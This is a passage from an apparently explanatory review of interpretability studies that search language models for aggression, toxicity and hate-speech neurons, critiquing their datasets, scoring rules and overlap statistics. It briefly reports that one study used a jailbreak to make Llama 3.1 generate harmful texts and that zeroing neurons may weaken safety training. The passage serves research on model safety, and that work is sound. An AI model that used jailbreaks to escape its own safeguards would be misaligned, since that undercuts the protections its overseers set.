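Because the score depends only on the ratio of the two rates, it favours neurons that rarely fire. Suppose neuron A fires on 0.02% of aggressive tokens and 0.001% of non-aggressive ones, while neuron B fires on 60% and 20%. A gets an entropy of 0.19 and B gets 0.56, so A ranks higher even though it fires on almost no aggressive tokens. A neuron that responds to one unusual word can easily have rates like A's.

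The two sets of texts differed in many ways besides aggression. For the aggressive set, Lee and colleagues started with 574 harmful sentences from AdvBench, a collection for testing attacks on chat models. They used a jailbreak to make Llama 3.1 write two million similar texts, scored these with Perspective API, and kept the million with the highest toxicity scores. For the other set, they started with dialogues about positive emotions such as gratitude, joy and pride, and kept the million generated texts with the lowest scores. So they compared harmful text with warm text. A neuron that fires on crime or weapons could get a low entropy, and so could a neuron that fires on anything except personal stories with a happy ending. A third set of neutral texts, such as recipes or tax advice, would help separate these neurons from ones that respond to aggression.

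Lee and colleagues also used different prompts for the two sets. They presented each aggressive text as the model's answer to a request for the most aggressive words and actions it could think of, and each non-aggressive text as the answer to a request for the most peaceful ones. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so even the word "and" could activate different neurons in the two sets simply because "violent" came shortly before it in one and "peaceful" in the other. Using the same prompt for both would have avoided this.

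To test the neurons, the researchers asked the models 75 provocative questions and measured how often the answers were aggressive. The rate in Qwen2.5-7B rose from 3% to as much as 36%, and the other three models showed smaller increases. These are the highest values across many combinations of layers, manipulation methods and numbers of neurons. The peak for Qwen came from setting neurons to zero, which raised aggression more than fixing them at their typical level in aggressive text. If the neurons simply produced aggression, setting them to zero should have made the model less aggressive. Perhaps some of them help the model recognise and refuse aggressive requests, or perhaps zeroing about 8% of the neurons in the middle layers weakened its safety training generally.

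### The same score in seven languages

In *SEDATE*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2026) used the entropy score to test whether models rely on the same aggression neurons in different languages. They kept only neurons that fire more on the aggressive texts, so the direction of preference is clear. They also divided the number of activations by the number of documents instead of the number of tokens. Taken literally, this makes the result depend on document length, which dividing by tokens would avoid. A neuron that fires on one token in ten, whatever the text, will be active ten times in a 100-token document and five times in a 50-token document. If the aggressive documents are the 100-token ones, the neuron will appear to prefer aggression by two to one.

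Basu and colleagues take their "aggressive" texts from TechHazardQA, a set of harmful questions, mostly about technology. Such questions need not be aggressive in the ordinary sense, or hate speech, as when someone politely asks for help building a weapon. The harmless texts come from a language model with strong safety training, but the paper doesn't name the model or give the instructions it received. The two sets therefore differ in who wrote them and may also differ in subject, format and length. A neuron could rank highly because it responds to dangerous technology or to the smooth style of a chatbot.

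Basu and colleagues then machine-translated both sets from English into French, German, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Japanese. To check the translations, they translated them back into English and kept those that stayed close to the original. This makes the content comparable across languages, but it also copies most of the differences between the two sets into every language. If the English texts led to neurons for technology, the Japanese ones probably would too.

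Basu and colleagues measure agreement between two languages by the Jaccard overlap between their sets of top-ranked neurons, and they define the neurons that all seven languages share as the core set. They conclude that the circuit for aggression is largely the same across languages. However, the paper reports no overlap values, so readers can't judge how large the shared part is. An overlap above chance would be easy to reach, because two random sets that each contain 1% of a model's neurons have an expected overlap of about 0.005, and seven such sets would almost certainly have no neuron in common. A more useful comparison would be the overlap for an unrelated contrast, such as sports texts versus cooking texts, translated in the same way.

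Intervening on the core set made the models safer. The full method turns the neurons down when they become unusually active, pushes the model's internal state towards the state that harmless text produces, and switches to a fixed refusal if neither works. In the base version of Mistral, this cut the share of unsafe English answers by 56 percentage points. The method also worked on four other sets of harmful questions and in four other languages, so the result doesn't depend on the wording of TechHazardQA. But the refusals and the push towards harmless text must account for some of the improvement, and the other data sets also consist of harmful requests.

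A test of side effects gives the best clue to what the neurons respond to. The method barely affected mathematics and question answering, but it made summaries of news articles worse in several models. The standard measure of overlap with a reference summary fell by up to 5.2 points in the paper's table, although its text gives 7.6. Basu and colleagues explain that articles describing violence or crime can activate the aggression neurons. They had set the threshold so that their harmless texts would almost never reach it. Those texts evidently contained too little about violence to show that the neurons respond to violence as a subject as well as to aggressive intent.

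### Pairs that differ in only one respect

Pairing toxic and neutral sentences is one way to avoid such mismatches. ParaDetox is a data set of toxic sentences, each with a neutral paraphrase. A made-up example of such a pair is "Some damn fool wrecked the budget" and "Someone mismanaged the budget". Both sentences are about the same event, so a neuron that responds to budgets will fire equally on both. This benefit remains when activations are averaged over each group. The mean on all the toxic sentences minus the mean on all the neutral ones equals the average difference within pairs, so anything that is the same within every pair cancels out.

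Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, used ParaDetox to find which layers are most involved in toxicity in five small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. One of their methods works backwards from the output to measure how strongly each layer is involved in the model's uncertainty about the next token, then compares toxic sentences with neutral ones. In TinyLlama, the five feed-forward layers with the largest differences were all among the first six. In Llama-3.2-3B, they were layers 19 to 23, near the end. They tested both models on the same kind of sentence pairs, so the data are unlikely to explain the contrast. They conclude that toxicity is difficult to localise because its position varies between architectures.

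The evidence from their other method, which compares average activations directly, is less clean. They report Qwen2.5's results on ParaDetox but those of Phi-2 and Gemma on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that they split at a toxicity score of 0.5. The openings are not paired, so the toxic ones may well differ from the rest in topic too. In the later layers, toxicity appears mainly in the feed-forward layers for Phi-2 and mainly in attention for Gemma. One can compare these two models with each other, but not with Qwen2.5, which was tested on different data. The method also adds up the size of the differences in each layer, so a layer whose activations are all twice as large gets twice the score.

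The method marks neurons whose difference is above the 90th percentile in their layer, so it always marks about a tenth of them, even in a layer that has nothing to do with toxicity. The share of the layer's total difference that comes from the marked neurons is more informative. If all neurons differed equally, that share would be about 10%.

For hate speech, pairs like those in ParaDetox have a more basic limitation. The paraphrase keeps the meaning and removes the rude words, so the two sentences differ mainly in those words. This suits a search for toxicity, but hate speech can be polite. For example, if the hateful sentence is a slur followed by "are born thieves", and the paraphrase replaces the slur with the neutral name of the group, both versions are hateful. A neuron that responded to the hateful claim would fire equally on both and get an AUROC of 0.5, while a neuron that detected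 slurs would get 1.

Pairs for hate speech would have to keep the words similar and change whether the sentence attacks a group. For instance, "People from that country are born thieves" could be paired with "People from that country are tired of being called born thieves". Such pairs are harder to produce at scale, because an annotator can't simply rewrite a hateful sentence politely. Like a word list, the choice of pairs also sets a working definition of hate speech, because only what differs within a pair can contribute to the score.

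### Skews in hate speech collections

Researchers who use existing collections of hateful posts depend on how someone else gathered and labelled the posts. Researchers studying hate speech classifiers found many of the known problems with these collections between 2017 and 2022, before the recent interest in neurons.

A random sample of social media contains very little hate speech, so collectors often search for likely words. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, then asked crowdworkers to label a sample of the results as hate speech, merely offensive, or neither. At least three workers labelled each tweet (*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, 2022). The word list therefore shaped the data before anyone labelled it, and hateful tweets without a listed term had little chance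 of being included. One advantage of the search is that it also brought in the harmless tweets, so they contain the same kinds of words, and a neuron can't score well just by responding to Hatebase terms.

With three labels, someone looking for hate neurons also has to decide how to treat the tweets that are offensive but not hateful, which make up most of the dataset. Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of the hateful tweets, 90% of the offensive tweets and 10% of those labeled "neither". If only the "neither" tweets are negatives, its AUROC is 0.90. If the offensive tweets also count as negatives, they make up 82% of the negatives, and the same neuron's AUROC falls to 0.57.

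Wang (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Network Hate Speech Classifiers*, shows that the search terms used to collect tweets can affect what a network's units respond to. She trained a small classifier on these tweets (it was neither a transformer nor a language model) and looked at the tweets that most strongly activated each of the 100 units in one of its last layers. One unit responded to sports, which Wang traces to the search term "yankee", which brought in tweets about baseball. Another responded to Dutch tweets, because one search term, a misogynistic insult in English, is spelled like the Dutch word for "how". Several units responded to a common misogynistic insult, but none clearly distinguished sexist uses from casual ones.

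Wang also put each word in the data into the sentence "they call you ___" and noted which ones the classifier labelled as hate speech. After filtering, 101 words remained, and only 26 of them were Hatebase terms or their plurals. The others included "waffle", informal spellings such as "boutta" for "about to", and the name of a Pokémon character. She concludes that the classifier is biased against certain written dialects.

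The labels may contribute to that bias. According to *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3* (2021), a 2019 study by Davidson and colleagues found racial bias in five sets of Twitter data, where tweets in African American English were more likely to be labeled "abusive". A neuron that responds to features of this dialect would then score above 0.5 for abuse, even if the tweets that activated it were harmless. Turning it down could make the model worse at writing or understanding the dialect.

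Names of minority groups cause a similar problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) used a public set of Wikipedia comments and a synthetic test set to show that imbalances in training data can bias a toxicity classifier on texts that mention such names. In an example from the Jigsaw slides, a classifier gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." a toxicity score of 0.82. Groups that people often attack appear disproportionately in toxic comments, so the classifier learned to treat their names as a sign of toxicity. To reduce this bias, Jigsaw added 4,620 presumably harmless examples from Wikipedia articles, as negatives, to the original 127,820 examples.

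This imbalance probably matters less for a search like AURA's than for one aimed at hate speech. If the names of minority groups appear in 6% of toxic comments and 2% of harmless ones, a neuron that fires only on those names has an AUROC of 0.52, and AURA leaves 96% of its response intact. In a hate speech collection, nearly every positive example may name a group, and the same neuron could score 0.9, as in the table above.

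Careful sampling removes only some of these skews. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) chose four English datasets collected without keyword searches, from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They scored each token by how much more often it appears in hateful posts than it would if the token and the label were unrelated. A token that makes up 3% of the words in hateful posts and 1% of the words overall gets a score of log 3. The top tokens differed by platform. They were mostly about race on Stormfront and more often about religion on Gab, while on Twitter they included "trump" and the abbreviation for a retweet.

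Two annotators then sorted the 200 tokens that were most predictive across all four platforms. They classed slurs, swear words and words such as "kill" as authentic signs of hate speech, and "Muslims", "women", "country" and "kids" as spurious, because these are ordinary words that happened to predict the label. Spurious tokens would also affect a ranking of neurons. Examples from Gab would favor neurons that respond to Islam or Judaism, and examples from Stormfront would favor neurons that respond to race.

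When searching for neurons, it seems better to keep group names and make them equally common in both sets of examples than to remove them all. An attack on a group has to refer to the group somehow, so the name carries some information. When Ramponi and Tonelli used the group names on their list to correct a classifier, it wrongly flagged fewer posts that mention minorities on other platforms, but it also became less reliable there overall.

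The neuron studies of 2025 and 2026 mostly don't use these older collections, but they have similar problems. Lee and colleagues used Perspective API to choose half of their generated aggressive texts. If the service scores texts that mention gay people or Muslims too high, as the classifier in the Jigsaw slides did, the aggressive set will contain too many of them. Beniwal and Singh's division of RealToxicityPrompts has a related weakness. It relies on scores from an automatic classifier, and two sentence openings scored 0.49 and 0.51 go into different groups even though their scores are almost the same.

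## How much do the neurons change when the data change?

Nobody appears to have published a direct answer for hate speech. A simple test would be to search one language model for hate neurons twice, using the same scoring rule but two different word lists or collections of hateful posts, and count the neurons found both times. Kavuri and colleagues used a single list and a single set of comments. Basu and colleagues compared aggression neurons across languages but gave no overlap values. Beniwal and Singh have most of what this test would need for toxicity, since they drew 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral texts from each of two collections and studied the same five models with both. However, their main conclusions are about layers.

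The closest evidence is about concepts other than hate speech, and some of it comes from image models. In some of these studies, nearly all the neurons stayed the same when the data changed, and in others none did.

### One neuron, two labels

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) twice labelled the neurons of the same network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used images from ADE20k (19,733 images) the first time and Pascal (10,103 images) the second. The labelling method both times was NetDissect, which compares the parts of each image where a neuron fires strongly with the parts that people have marked as "horse", "chair" and so on, then gives the neuron the label that matches best.

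Of the 123 neurons that responded strongly enough to get a label in both rounds, 69 got two very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled a pool table neuron with ADE20k and a horse neuron with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the labels differed because the neurons were polysemantic, with each responding to both concepts, and found that only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both of their labels.

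The labels for the other 62 neurons probably fit poorly to begin with. NetDissect scores each match from 0 to 1 and accepts anything above 0.04. Neuron 239 scored 0.07 for pool tables and 0.17 for horses. A label can therefore be the best of several poor candidates, and the candidates depend on the images. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

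A search for hate neurons runs in the other direction, from a concept to the neurons, and Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested something closer to that. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one probe on ADE20k and another on Pascal, then compared the probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The probes predicted their concepts well, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88, but the average similarity between them was below 0.1. The two probes for "rock" had a similarity of −0.02. A researcher with only one of the image sets would have had a good probe for rocks, but no sign that another good probe had nearly unrelated weights.

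### An illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the same problem with text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a 2018 transformer that turns sentences into vectors. The researchers used "neuron" to mean one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for a sentence, not a feed-forward neuron as in the earlier sections. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences that gave it the highest value.

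When they did this with questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. With passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. With novels, they were about characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie, and any one of these patterns would have looked convincing by itself.

Neuron 221 was typical. Annotators studied 25 randomly chosen neurons across four collections of text. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists of top sentences, compared with only 14% of the lists of random sentences. But the patterns changed from one collection to the next, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions, which mix all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions, produced patterns just as often as single neurons did.

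Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The collections occupy such different regions of BERT's internal space that a simple classifier can usually identify which collection a sentence came from. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction are likely to share a topic. Finally, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator averaged 0.56 patterns per list and another averaged 1.6.

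Maps can illustrate the first two reasons. Italy's northernmost towns are in the Alps, and Australia's are in the tropics. Someone with only a map of Italy might conclude that "north" means mountains, and someone with only a map of Australia might conclude that it means heat.

Some neurons kept the same meaning in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences by a neuron's value, cut them into five equal groups, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for about 2% of pairs, which is far more than chance would produce but a small fraction of the rate within any one collection. The words with the most such neurons included "can", "is" and "that".

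For hate speech, the illusion is most dangerous when a researcher reads a neuron's top posts from a single platform. If the most extreme posts on Gab happen to be about Islam, many different neurons could look like detectors of anti-Muslim hatred. AUROC is less vulnerable to this because it uses all the posts and compares them with harmless ones. Still, a high AUROC on one platform could reflect a direction that separates hateful from harmless posts only on that platform.

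### How to read an overlap

The remaining studies mostly report how many neurons two searches have in common, and these figures are easy to misread. Two random sets of a and b neurons from a model with N neurons share ab/N neurons on average. In GPT-2 Large, which has 184,320 neurons, two random sets of 100 share an average of about 0.05.

Suppose two hate lists each produce 100 neurons in GPT-2 Large, and the sets share 20. That is about 370 times as many as expected by chance, which is strong evidence that the two searches are picking up something in common. But changing the list replaced 80 of the 100 neurons, and the Jaccard overlap is only 20/180, or 0.11, so the result is poor support for a claim to have found *the* hate neurons of the model.

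*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) shows why both figures are needed. The study looked for neurons that distinguish machine-written from human-written text, and repeated the search with text from different language models. The average Jaccard overlap between two sets of neurons was 0.073, while two random sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 0.003. Most of the neurons therefore differed between sets, but the overlap was still 24 times what chance would give.

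The overlap expected by chance also depends on the size of the sets. If a method marks a tenth of all neurons, as Beniwal and Singh's does within each layer, two unrelated searches will have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.05 by chance. With sets of ten, like the one Kavuri and colleagues found, one shared neuron gives the same 0.05, although in GPT-2 Large even that would be very unlikely by chance. Real searches are never completely random. If a scoring rule favours neurons in the last layers or neurons that fire often, two searches for unrelated concepts will share more than the ab/N neurons expected from random selection.

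An upper reference point, the overlap between searches that use different examples from the same collection, is just as useful. Some neurons will change even between these searches, for instance because a neuron slips from 95th place to 105th and misses a cutoff at 100. If the neurons found with two different collections overlap by 0.35, changing the collection had little effect when two halves of one collection give an overlap of 0.40, but a large effect when they give 0.90. Researchers can estimate this reference point with resampling methods such as the bootstrap.

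For toxicity, the neurons may change a lot even when the examples come from the same data set. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports an experiment in which ten probes each learned from a different sample of 500 comments from one collection. The average cosine similarity between the probes' weights was only 0.25, which the paper attributes to each sample capturing different aspects of toxicity. Another likely reason is that language models usually have more than 500 activations per layer, so many different probes can fit 500 comments equally well. The experiment compared whole sets of weights, though, and the top neurons might have been more stable.

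### When the neurons stay the same

The best evidence for stability comes from *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to know whether language models group everyday concepts such as "cat" and "dog" as people do, and first had to make sure that they could find the same neurons twice. Their method, also called ExpertLens, treats each neuron as a classifier, as AURA does, but scores it by average precision, a relative of AUROC, and counts neurons above a threshold as experts on the concept.

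Researchers had language models write 7,000 sentences for each concept. They then drew up to 500 sentences about the concept and 1,000 or 2,000 about other concepts, identified the expert neurons in GPT-2, and repeated this eight times with new draws. The sets of expert neurons had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.8. Repeated sentences can't explain much of that overlap, because two independent draws of 500 from 7,000 would share only about 36 sentences. Changing the number of sentences or the model that wrote them also made little difference.

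So a concept can have a stable set of neurons, and a few hundred examples can be enough to find it. But all eight draws came from the same pool, made with the same prompts, so the result belongs with the upper reference point described above. It doesn't show what would happen with sentences from another source. Everyday concepts are also easier cases than hate speech. The researchers asked for sentences that contain the concept, so a neuron that fires on the word "cat" would pass the test in every draw. No single word identifies hate speech in this way. If most posts in a collection contained the same slur, a search might be equally stable, but it would find neurons for that slur.

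One result suggests that the negative examples matter, because the strictest sets of experts overlapped less with 2,000 negative sentences than with 1,000. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that a larger negative set is more likely to include sentences related to the concept, such as a sentence about cats that also mentions a dog.

In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish harmful requests, such as a request for help building a bomb, from harmless ones, so that they could retrain only those neurons to make chat models safer. When they replaced the harmful requests with a set from another source, the old and new sets of neurons had a Jaccard overlap of 0.90. Training the probe again with a different random seed changed the neurons more, giving an overlap of 0.77.

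This is the strongest evidence against the idea that new data always means new neurons. However, Behrouzi and colleagues changed only the harmful requests and kept the same harmless prompts, which came from a collection of reasoning questions. Both sets of harmful requests may differ from reasoning questions in the same ways, such as length, subject and phrasing, and neurons that respond to those differences would turn up both times. The experiment also can't show what happens when the negatives change, which is what made an excellent swearing neuron useless in the earlier example with encyclopedia sentences and rude posts.

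A high overlap can also come from a flaw that two data sets share. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) tracked which neurons a code model used for different programming constructs, such as loops, during training. Neurons that left one construct's set seemed to move to constructs that shared a word with it, 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as expected by chance. But some of the shared words appeared in a construct's positive prompts and never in its negative ones, which was enough to bring the neurons for those words into its set. When the researchers excluded these cases, the rate fell below chance. Similarly, two hate speech collections could yield overlapping sets of neurons only because the same slur is common in the hateful posts of both and absent from the harmless ones.

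### When they change

In the study of machine-written text, the sets of neurons overlapped more when the sources were similar. The sets for text from any two chat-style models, which are trained to follow instructions, overlapped by 0.08 to 0.24. The overlap between GPT-2 and MPT, which have no such training, was 0.12. The overlap between a chat-style model and either of these two was at most 0.05, and it was zero for three pairs. Machine-written text therefore seems to include at least two kinds of writing with mostly different neurons.

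"Hate speech" is at least as mixed. By analogy, two collections of racist posts might give similar neurons, while a racist collection and a sexist one might share few. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examined the closely related subject of social bias. It divided one data set by the kind of bias and searched three models for the neurons behind each kind. The overlap between two kinds ranged from 11% to 81%. In a small Gemma model, for example, it was 43% for bias against older people and bias against disabled people. Dividing the same data set by language gave lower overlaps, from 7% to 31%, and the pairs that included Filipino were consistently low.

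The range of overlap across kinds of bias is too wide to predict much about the overlap between two hate speech collections. But it suggests that a researcher comparing two collections should first check which groups the posts attack. Otherwise, a low overlap might mean only that one collection is mostly about religion and the other mostly about gender.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) comes closest to the missing experiment in its design, because it searched one model, Gemma 3 4B, for neurons tied to one concept using three sets of questions. The concept was hallucination, meaning that a model gives a false answer as if it were true. The searches with trivia questions and biomedical questions found 4 neurons in common, a Jaccard overlap of 0.29. The searches with biomedical questions and the third set found no neurons in common.

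An overlap of 0.29 with 4 shared neurons means the two sets contained only 14 distinct neurons in total. Sharing 4 by chance is almost impossible in a model of that size, but when sets are this small, sharing none is weak evidence that they are unrelated.

### Data or method?

Changing the scoring rule can alter which neurons a researcher finds as much as changing the data can. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, ran six ranking methods on the same labelled text and compared the neurons they found for grammatical categories, such as nouns. Two of the methods compare activations directly, and the other four use probes. As in the BERT studies above, a neuron here is one of the 768 numbers in a layer's output.

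For parts of speech in BERT, each method's average Jaccard overlap with the other five was between 0.09 and 0.27, compared with 0.02 for random sets. Fan and colleagues emphasise that the best methods share more than 60% of their top neurons. That figure is higher partly because it is a different measure, as two lists of equal length that share 60% of their neurons have a Jaccard overlap of 0.43. The averages also include the weaker methods.

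Fan and colleagues treat agreement between methods as a sign that the methods have found the right neurons. That is reasonable when the labels are nouns and verbs. But with a skewed hate speech collection, all six methods would use the same skewed examples and might agree closely on the wrong neurons.

| What changed | Concept and model | Jaccard overlap | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from one pool | Everyday concepts, GPT-2 | About 0.8 | Fedzechkina and colleagues |
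| Set of harmful requests | Harmful requests, chat model | 0.90 | Behrouzi and colleagues |
| Set of questions | Hallucination, Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 for one pair, 0 for another | *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* |
| Source of the positive examples | Machine-written text, BERT | 0 to 0.24 | *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* |
| Ranking method | Parts of speech, BERT | Averages of 0.09 to 0.27 | Fan and colleagues |

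The rows differ in model, concept and set size, so they can't show whether data or method matters more. Testing that would require varying both in the same model. But changing the method can replace most of the neurons even when the data stay fixed. The overlaps between methods are in the same range as those between different question sets or sources of machine-written text.

Even after choosing a ranking method, a researcher has to decide which number counts as a neuron's activation. In many newer models, each feed-forward neuron computes two numbers from the internal state, a gate and a second signal, and multiplies them. Suppose neuron A has a gate of 0.1 and a second signal of 30, while neuron B has a gate of 5 and a second signal of 0.02. B ranks higher by the gate, but A's product is 3 and B's is 0.1, so A has far more influence on what the model computes next.

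In *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) studied neurons for factual relations, such as the one between a product and the company that makes it. They report that the choice of internal signal affects the results. An earlier study, *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025), had described such neurons as stable.

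Hirlimann and colleagues also found no strong set of neurons for the relation between products and companies in general. When they narrowed the relation to cars and their makers, switching off the neurons had a much clearer effect. They conclude that the broad relation is a mixture of different things and that the search had not simply failed. The same could be true of hate speech. If a model processes antisemitic conspiracy theories and insults against women differently, the neurons found for "hate speech" will depend on how much of each the data contain, and no dataset will identify the one correct set.

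### Can different neurons carry the same information?

Two searches can overlap little and still find the same information, because many neurons fire together. For example, if a model had 100 pairs of neurons, and both neurons in each pair fired on exactly the same texts, a method that needs only one from each pair might choose at random. Two searches would then share about 50 of their 100 neurons, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.33, although both sets carry identical information. With groups of ten identical neurons instead of pairs, the expected overlap would be only about 0.05.

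This problem mainly affects probes, particularly those with a penalty that favours a few specialised neurons. Once such a probe uses one of two neurons with matching activations, the other adds nothing. A method like AURA scores each neuron separately, so both get the same AUROC and AURA dampens both. Fan and colleagues' results fit this account. They found that neurons in BERT's last layer are highly correlated. The probe with this penalty agreed much less with the consensus of all the methods in that layer (0.40) than in the middle layer (0.55). For a method that compares average activations, agreement was only slightly lower in the last layer (0.52) than in the middle layer (0.55).

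To check whether two sets of neurons carry the same information, one can train a probe on the neurons found with one data set and test it on the other data set. The hallucination study did this for every pair of question sets. The probes predicted hallucinations on the new questions each time, even for the pair with no neurons in common. The researchers conclude that each set of neurons captures part of a more general signal.

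Successful transfer doesn't show what a probe is detecting. A probe for hate speech could transfer from Gab to Stormfront because it detects attacks on groups, or because the names of minorities are more common in the hateful posts on both platforms. The test is more informative if the second data set doesn't share the first one's skews.

Neurons with no special connection to a label can also predict it well. When Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on 100 randomly chosen neurons from a BERT layer, it identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, compared with 95% to 98% for the 100 neurons selected by ranking methods. If information about hate speech is spread as widely, two researchers could find entirely different sets of neurons that both predict the label well. Either set might work as a detector, and switching off different sets can also have the same effect, but neither researcher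 could claim to have found the place where the model stores its concept of hate speech.

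## Do the neurons respond to hateful meaning or to particular words?

Two searches can find the same neurons without showing whether those neurons respond to hateful meaning or to particular words. The methods of Basu and colleagues, Beniwal and Singh, and Kavuri and colleagues could rank both a neuron for slurs and a neuron for hateful meaning highly. Telling them apart requires texts that contain slurs but aren't hateful, or that are hateful but contain no slurs.

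### Five cases

The table lists five kinds of text and shows which neurons would fire on each if every neuron did exactly what its name suggests. The first example is based on a test sentence discussed below, and the rest are invented.

| Text | Slur neuron | Swearing neuron | Group-name neuron | Hateful-meaning neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate without slurs: a post that a named group "belong in a zoo" | No | No | Yes | Yes |
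| Swearing without hate: "Where the hell are my keys?" | No | Yes | No | No |
| A slur quoted in order to object to it: "He called her a [slur], and it was cruel" | Yes | No | No | No |
| A reclaimed slur: a gay man cheerfully applies a homophobic slur to himself | Yes | No | No | No |
| A neutral mention: "Two Muslims live next door" | No | No | Yes | No |

No single row of the table is enough to show that a neuron responds to hateful meaning. Hateful text without slurs identifies a neuron that responds only to slurs, because the neuron stays inactive. A neuron that responds to group names still activates on that text if it names a group, so only the neutral mention shows that the neuron is responding to the name rather than the hate.

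Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who shouts a slur at a neighbour uses it, while someone who quotes the slur to report what the neighbour was called only mentions it. Mentions are common in counterspeech, or replies that oppose hate speech. Tone doesn't make these replies easier to recognise. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) found that counterspeech in hateful Reddit forums was 88% more toxic than other posts without hate speech. A neuron that responds to hostility could therefore fire on counterspeech too.

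### What HateCheck tests

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote sentences for all five cases, although they wrote them to test hate speech classifiers, not neurons. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, several of whom complained that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it. From this they built 29 tests containing 3,728 short texts. Eighteen of the tests cover kinds of hate speech, and 11 cover harmless text that resembles it.

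Each harmless text differs minimally from a hateful one. For example, "I hate immigrants" becomes "I love immigrants". Röttger and colleagues made most of the texts from templates, filling in each of seven groups in turn so that every group appears equally often. Five annotators labelled each text, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than four labelled as intended. They also left out humour, because their interviewees disagreed about when a joke is hateful.

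They tested two versions of BERT, one trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets and the other on a larger Twitter collection, along with two commercial services. The table gives the percentage of texts each system classified correctly, except for SiftNinja, a commercial service that labelled nearly everything harmless.

| Test | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, other tweets | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
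| Implicit hate | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 |
| Hate expressed with a slur | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| Harmless swearing | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Neutral mentions of groups | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Hate quoted in order to denounce it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |

The BERT model trained on Davidson's tweets seems to have classified reclaimed slurs mostly by which slur appeared, as a word list would. It misclassified every reclaimed use of three homophobic slurs, but correctly classified 89.5% of reclaimed uses of a racial slur and 100% of those of a misogynistic one.

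The same three classifiers did much better with swearing, performing well on both harmless swearing and hate that contains swear words. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the classifiers can tell different uses of profanity apart. That conclusion may be too strong, because in the printed examples the hateful sentence names a group and the harmless one doesn't, so a classifier could pass by reacting to group names. This explanation is plausible for the first BERT, which flagged about four in five neutral mentions of groups, but it fits Perspective poorly, since Perspective flagged only about one in six.

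### Scoring neurons on HateCheck

To test neurons, a researcher could run the same texts through a language model, record each neuron's activation, and compute a separate AUROC for each contrast, such as hateful slurs against reclaimed slurs. A neuron that responds to slurs regardless of meaning would score 0.5 on that contrast and close to 1 on hateful slurs against neutral mentions. A neuron that responds to hateful meaning would score highly on both.

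A single AUROC for the whole suite would be misleading. Going by the printed examples, about 94% of the hateful texts name a group, but so do about 65% of the harmless ones. A neuron that fired only on group names, and on all of them, would get 0.64, which might be mistaken for weak sensitivity to hate. A neuron that fired only on slurs would get about 0.48, because only one of the 18 hateful tests is built around slurs, so it would look useless even though it responds to a real feature of the text.

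Passing one contrast is weak evidence that a neuron responds to hateful meaning. A neuron that fires on the word "hate", or on any strong dislike, will separate "I hate immigrants" from "I love immigrants". HateCheck has a test that would catch such a neuron, with sentences such as "I really can't stand cauliflower." A neuron's worst score across all the contrasts is probably the most informative figure.

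Models like GPT-2 process text from left to right, which can also distort the results. "They belong in a zoo" and "They belong in a zoo, he said, and we walked out" are identical up to the word "zoo", so every neuron has the same activation there in both. If the researcher keeps each neuron's maximum over all tokens, as AURA does, the second sentence can never score lower than the first, and even a neuron that tracked the meaning perfectly would fail the test. Measuring the activation at the end of the text avoids this, because by then the model has processed the objection.

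No published study seems to score neurons on HateCheck, although a limited search could have missed one. The closest work is a check in *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), which looks for neurons that carry racial information. It uses ToxiGen, a machine-generated data set for detecting implicit hate speech, to compare a neuron's average activation on texts about one racial group with its average activation on texts about others. A large difference would show that the neuron responds to the group. Testing whether it also responds to hatred of the group would require comparing hateful and harmless texts about that same group.

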